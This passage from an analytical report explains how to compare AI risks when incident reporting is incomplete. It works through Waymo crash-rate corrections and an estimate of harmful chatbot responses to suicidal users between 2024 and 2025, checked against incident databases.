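The analyst can also turn such a judgment into a probability, by applying Mengesha and colleagues' uncertainty factor *u* to the reporting ratio. Suppose the best guess is that both products' harms are equally likely to reach the database, with a 95% chance that the ratio lies between 1/*u* and *u*. On a logarithmic scale with a normal distribution, the probability that the ranking is right is

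Φ(1.96 · ln *k* / ln *u*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This treats the report rates as exact and assumes no prior reason to think either product safer.

| Ratio of report rates, *k* | *u* = 2 | *u* = 3 | *u* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 87% | 77% | 64% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 89% | 72% |
| 5 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 91% |
| 10 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 97.5% |

If reporting could easily differ tenfold between two products, the one with twice the report rate has only a 72% chance of being riskier. The result also depends on the best guess of how reporting differs. For X and Y, a *u* of 3 gives an 88% chance that X is riskier. That figure is wrong because the analyst assumed equal reporting, when coverage was better where X's users lived. An analyst who knows of such a difference should centre the range on it.

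With more than two products, the report rates may be far enough apart to rank some pairs but not others. Suppose three chatbots have report rates of 20, 6 and 4 per million user-months, and the analyst thinks the share of incidents reported could differ between them by a factor of 3 at most. The first chatbot is riskier than the other two, since 20/6 is 3.3 and 20/4 is 5. The other two rates differ by a factor of only 1.5, so the analyst should leave those chatbots unranked instead of putting them second and third.

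For some lists, an analyst can't state a threshold. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Among the companies that don't file, TikTok, Anthropic and X, the social network, come next. These companies' products share no unit of exposure, so an analyst can't calculate *k*. The figures show which companies appear most often in the records, but they don't support ranking the companies by risk.

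## Driverless cars and chatbots: two attempts with real data

Driverless cars come closest to having the records a fair comparison needs. A crash leaves physical evidence, American regulators require the operator to report it, and miles are an obvious unit of exposure. Santoro calls autonomous vehicles the one area of AI where the denominator problem "largely does not exist", but in practice this is true only of Waymo, which chooses to publish its mileage. Nobody has such records for chatbots, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate harmful conversations from traffic figures and OpenAI's test results.

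### What robotaxi operators have to report

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. Until June 2025 this rule, the Standing General Order, covered any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. NHTSA then raised the threshold to roughly the level of damage at which human drivers have to call the police. A drop in reports after that date could therefore be due entirely to the higher threshold.

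Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how far their vehicles drive, but Waymo volunteers this figure for its robotaxis. It reports a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026.

Companies may file incomplete reports even when the law requires full ones. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a settlement between NHTSA and Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. Cruise had failed to report fully on a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

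### From 372 reports to 64 crashes

Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They collected 1,692 crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and found that these covered only 977 separate incidents. General Motors and Cruise, for instance, had each filed a report on every Cruise crash. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads, that involved a human driving, or that were not really crashes. Of the 736 that remained, 372 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

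These cars had travelled 50 million miles, so they had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 1.8 times as high, but it includes every scrape the company had to report, while the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police.

To make the two rates comparable, the researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to the expensive sensors that stick out of driverless cars. They judged that 64 of the 372 crashes were reportable, or might have been. That gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. The ranking reversed with no change in mileage because the researchers had applied the same definition of a crash to both groups.

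The judgments are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, because Waymo's rate would match the human one only if 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement, which they found in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. These percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 they had counted as reportable, so their conclusion that they had probably counted too many crashes rather than too few is doubtful. If the 16% also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, adding those crashes would raise its count of reportable crashes from 64 to about 113, and its rate would still be 44% below the human one.

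Analysts can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo shows the difference with national figures for 2022, when 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles. Dividing by the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove gives 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the comparable human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, compared with human drivers, as they are.

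The mix of cities hardly distorts this result, unlike the mix of regions for products X and Y. Waymo drove 56% of its miles in Phoenix, compared with 43% for the human drivers, but weighting the four cities' human rates by Waymo's mileage only lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%.

### Crashes that human drivers don't report

NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes that injure someone are never reported to the police, so the real number is 1/(1 − 0.32) = 1.47 times the reported number. Waymo therefore multiplies the injury crash rate for human drivers by 1.47.

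With this correction, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without it, the human rate would be 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo does not apply the correction to its other two main measures, for which it reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles.

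The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. But unlike with most AI products, we know which side reports more completely, because Waymo has to report every injury crash and its cars' sensors record impacts that a person might miss or ignore. So leaving out the correction makes Waymo look worse than it should. If human drivers report 68% of their injury crashes, Waymo could be as dangerous as they are only if it reported fewer than 18% of its own.

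A harder problem is that robotaxis often drive empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Crashes with empty cars had no recorded injury 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people in the car. This probably isn't a large part of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

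### Where and when the cars drive

Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy city centres, where people crash more often. Comparing Waymo with the average driver in the same county is therefore biased against Waymo. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), who all worked for Waymo, corrected for this in *Dynamic Benchmarks* by estimating how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo.

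They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell *s*, they divided human crashes by human miles to get the human crash rate, λ*ₛ*. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by the miles Waymo drove there, *m*ₛ:

adjusted human rate = Σ *m*ₛ · λ*ₛ* / Σ *m*ₛ.

This is direct standardisation with Waymo's own mileage as the common mix. Each human crash gets a weight equal to the cell's share of Waymo's miles divided by its share of human miles. If a cell has 2% of Waymo's miles and 1% of human miles, each human crash there counts twice. The method works because the analysts have both crashes and miles for each cell, which give them a crash rate. An incident database has no such independent rates to apply usage weights to.

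The table shows how much the adjustment raised the human crash rate, based on 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024. A value of 1.38 means people would crash 38% more often if they drove where Waymo does.

| Type of crash | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
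| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

The correction has to change as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district where people crash less often than elsewhere in the city. At that stage the multiplier was below 1, so the unadjusted comparison made Waymo look better than the adjusted one did. The multiplier rose above 1 as the company moved into the busier north-east.

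Chen and colleagues also adjusted for time of day, using San Francisco traffic data from 2016. In the next table, a relative crash rate of 1 is the human average over the whole day.

| Time | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Relative rate of police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
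| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the crash rates by Waymo's miles gives an average of 1.08, while weighting them by human miles gives 1.00. With unrounded data, Chen and colleagues found an increase of 7%. The increase was 5% for injury crashes and 16% for crashes in which an airbag deployed. Time of day therefore seemed to matter much less than place, but the periods were long, and the last one combines the early evening with the hours after midnight.

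Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used finer traffic data from the company Inrix and adjusted for place, time and day of the week together. They found that between midnight and 4 a.m. people crash at two to nearly five times their average rate on weekdays and up to six times on weekends. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people drive 1.5% of their miles during these hours, while Waymo's cars drive four times that share.

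That study covers 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025, and the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted it after peer review. People who drove at the same places and times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, depending on the type of crash. Against this adjusted rate, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be between 69% and 75%. (Waymo's remaining 18% has to be multiplied by 1.41 to 1.71.)

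The next table shows how much each correction changes the result. The rows cover different periods and different crashes, so the effects can't simply be added up.

| Correction | What changes | Waymo compared with human drivers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Count only crashes a person would report | Waymo's rate falls from 7.4 to 1.28 per million miles | 83% more crashes, then 68% fewer |
| Add unreported human injury crashes | Human rate rises 1.47-fold | 74% fewer, then 82% fewer |
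| Match place, time and day | Human rate rises 1.41- to 1.71-fold | 69–75% fewer, then 82% fewer |

Only the first correction changes which side looks safer, but the choice of comparison area can matter as much as the other two together. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Underreporting and Waymo's concentration on risky streets explain roughly a twofold difference (1.47 × 1.38). Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 presumably comes from the IIHS team's use of the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes on its own benchmark and 76% fewer on theirs.

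People crash more at 2 a.m. partly because the roads are dark and partly because more drivers are drunk or tired, so adjusting for time raises the human crash rate partly because of who drives at night. This is reasonable for judging how robotaxis affect road safety compared with the traffic they join. But a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi wants to know how Waymo compares with a sober professional driver, whose crash rate at 2 a.m. is probably lower than the benchmark. Waymo says no public data on taxis or ride-hailing cover enough crash types and places to make that comparison.

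### Comparing Waymo with Tesla and other operators

Public data can't show whether Waymo's cars crash less often than Tesla's robotaxis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) explains that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Tesla also began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the period the IIHS study covers.

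The study gives crash counts for earlier operators. Of the crashes that a person might have reported, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. These figures include test drives with a human supervisor. Ranking the companies by these counts would penalise Waymo for driving more, and we can't divide the other companies' counts by their mileage.

We can still work out how many miles another company would need to match a given rate. Cruise had 41 such crashes without a human driver. Its driverless cars would have had to travel 32 million miles to match Waymo's rate of 1.28 per million, or about 10 million to match the human rate of 4.06. An upper limit on a company's mileage therefore gives a lower limit on its crash rate.

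An earlier paper, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), could compare Waymo and Cruise because California's Public Utilities Commission had collected mileage from both. It used about one million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. In San Francisco, Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, and Cruise had many more. The same reporting rules applied to both companies, so the low threshold for a reportable crash should affect them alike.

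But companies can follow the same rule differently. The IIHS researchers judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes might have gone to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. These percentages don't show whether Cruise's crashes were more serious or whether Cruise reported fewer trivial scrapes, which would raise the serious share without any difference in driving.

Companies also decide how much of each crash description to hide from the public. Nearly all the descriptions in the study contained redactions, and some were blacked out completely. Without a description, nobody can judge whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Counting only the crashes that met this test cut the total for Waymo's driverless cars almost sixfold. If one company discloses its descriptions and another doesn't, comparing the first company's filtered count with the second's unfiltered count could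 make equally safe fleets appear to differ almost sixfold.

Without mileage, researchers can still compare the kinds of crash a fleet has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files reports on driverless cars. If collisions at junctions make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, the cars avoid that type better than they avoid crashes in general. But the mix can't show which company is safer, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type per mile as another would have the same mix. So that crash rates can be calculated, Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles reported separately.

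### The question behind the chatbot study

The question that Mengesha and colleagues write out before looking for data follows a format they call SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. In the chatbot study the four parts are:

- Subject: conversations between people in the United States and conversational AI systems.
- Opportunity: the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
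- Risk event: the system encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it.
- Timeframe: a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025.

The wording determines what counts as harm. A bad response counts even if the user isn't hurt, and a conversation linked to a death counts no more than any other. A question about teenagers who died would need different data and might have a different answer.

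The authors then grade the evidence. They place the chatbot estimates of both harm and exposure in the second of four tiers, below direct measurements such as vehicle crash reports, because both estimates combine partial sources. The result gets the grade of its weakest input, so they have medium confidence in it.

Finally, they classify the change between the two years by whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure went up or down.

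| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently, perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring, since safeguards seem to work |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue with existing measures |

If the evidence is too weak or a trend is nearly flat, the case is unclassifiable. None of the labels describes the amount of harm. A product can be labeled "mitigating" while it harms more people every year, if its use grows fast enough.

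### Rebuilding the estimate

The authors start with ChatGPT's weekly users. In January 2024 there were 140 million worldwide, about 18% of them in the United States. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots, so they scale up to include the others:

140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 = 34 million American chatbot users.

By December 2025 the same method gives 243 million. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The paper applies that rate to 34 million people, which gives about 51,000 conversations a week. Filling in the months between the known figures and adding them up gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

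They estimate how many went badly by applying the shares of undesired responses they inferred from OpenAI's tests of its own models. For 2024, this gives 2.4 million harmful conversations (60% of 4 million). Below is an approximate reconstruction for 2025, assuming steady growth in users.

| Period in 2025 | Conversations (millions) | Share of undesired responses | Harmful conversations (millions) |
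|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August and September | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October to December | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |
| Whole year | 12.3 | 33% | 4.1 |

This agrees with the published totals of 12 million and 4 million. Harmful conversations rose 1.67-fold and all conversations threefold, so the share of conversations that were harmful fell to 1.67/3 = 0.56 of its former level. The paper inverts this division, printing 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the result is right apart from rounding.

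In the reconstruction, monthly harmful conversations rise from about 130,000 in January 2024 to about 640,000 in July 2025, then fall back to about 130,000 in December. The yearly totals show harm increasing, even though under these assumptions the monthly count ended 2025 about where it was in January 2024. The paper acknowledges that its method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

### Why the usage figures nearly cancel

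If *Eₜ* is the number of conversations in month *t* and *sₜ* the share that go badly, the yearly harm rate is

Σ *Eₜ* · *sₜ* / Σ *Eₜ*.

An error that multiplies every month's conversations by the same number does not change the rate. If OpenAI's 0.15% should have been 0.3%, there would be twice as many conversations and twice as many harmful ones, but the rate for 2025 would still be 33%. The same is true of the 18% American share. Usage affects the rate only because it grew during the year, which gives more weight to the later months, when responses were better. If use had been the same in every month of 2025, the rate would have been 40%. The test results alone therefore lower the estimate from 60% to 40%, and growth in use lowers it further to 33%.

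The result depends on whether OpenAI's tests describe chatbots in general. About 40% of web traffic went to other companies' products by the end of 2025, and the estimate relies on the assumption that these improved on the same dates and by the same amount as OpenAI's. Suppose instead that other chatbots handled 35% of conversations from August onwards and kept giving undesired responses 60% of the time. The rate of undesired responses for 2025 would then be 43%, so harm per conversation would have fallen by 29% instead of 44%.

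The tests are also an imperfect guide to ChatGPT itself. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. It had no figures for models before GPT-4o, and some of its charts showed relative changes without absolute percentages. Its older models also got worse as conversations grew longer, which matters because some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Still, the fall from 60% to 8% is large enough that ChatGPT's responses probably did improve, though the evidence that chatbots as a whole improved is much weaker.

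### How certain is the classification?

The 58.6% probability of "mitigating" is based on assumed uncertainties of a factor of 2 in both harm estimates and a factor of 1.5 in both exposure estimates. The classifier assigns 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", and counts a trend as flat if it changes by less than about 5%. The assumed uncertainties and the 5% threshold alone would give roughly 82%, 4% and 14%, respectively, so the classifier seems to allow for further uncertainty.

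It also draws the harm and exposure figures independently, although one was calculated from the other. In a random draw, the number of conversations may be 1.5 times too high while the number of harmful ones is too low. A mistake in the user figures could not cause that, because it would push both numbers in the same direction.

To allow for this, we can treat the share of bad responses as the separate source of error. If harm is uncertain by a factor of 2 and exposure accounts for a factor of 1.5 of that, the share is uncertain by a factor of about 1.75, since

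(ln 2)² − (ln 1.5)² ≈ (ln 1.75)².

The probability of "mitigating" under the simple rules then rises from 82% to 91%. Ignoring the shared inputs therefore makes the fall look less certain than the authors' assumptions imply. But a factor of 1.75 may be too small for a share they took from one company's tests and applied to all its competitors.

### What the incident databases show for the same years

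Mengesha and colleagues also used a language model to search the AIID for incidents that fit their question, and found 2 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Conversations tripled over the same period, so matches per million conversations doubled, from 0.5 to 1. An analyst who divided incidents by usage would conclude that chatbots had become twice as dangerous, but by the estimate from OpenAI's tests, they became almost half as dangerous.

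If both series measured the same harm, the share of harmful conversations that reached the AIID would have risen 3.6-fold. But only six of the 12 matches concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three others describe safety tests, and three cover broader patterns. One of those last three is about OpenAI's announcement of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so OpenAI added to the incident count by publishing figures that also served as evidence for the estimate.

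The table separates individual cases from other matches and includes the OECD's AIM. The last column divides each change by the threefold growth in conversations.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Change per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6-fold | 2-fold |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold | None |
| AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIM, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold | None |
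| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67-fold | 0.56-fold |

The apparent rise in danger disappears in both databases once we count only individual cases. The remaining gap between no change and a fall to 0.56 could easily be due to chance. The AIID has eight individual cases over the two years. If the risk per conversation had fallen by the estimated amount, we would expect five of the eight to be from 2025, and six were. Even the full set of 14 matches is weak evidence against the estimate, because if the estimate were right, 12 or more of them would still fall in 2025 about 6% of the time.

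The two kinds of data also measure partly different things. The estimate counts responses, while the databases mainly record deaths, injuries and the lawsuits that follow. Conversations may go on for months before a death, and the family may sue months after it, so an incident from 2025 can reflect how a chatbot behaved in 2024.

The people at risk may differ too. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and some teenagers prefer services such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, but the estimate includes no test results for it. ChatGPT could have become much safer for its typical user while the risk to these teenagers stayed the same or rose. The incident counts are too small to show whether that happened, and OpenAI's tests did not cover other companies' products.
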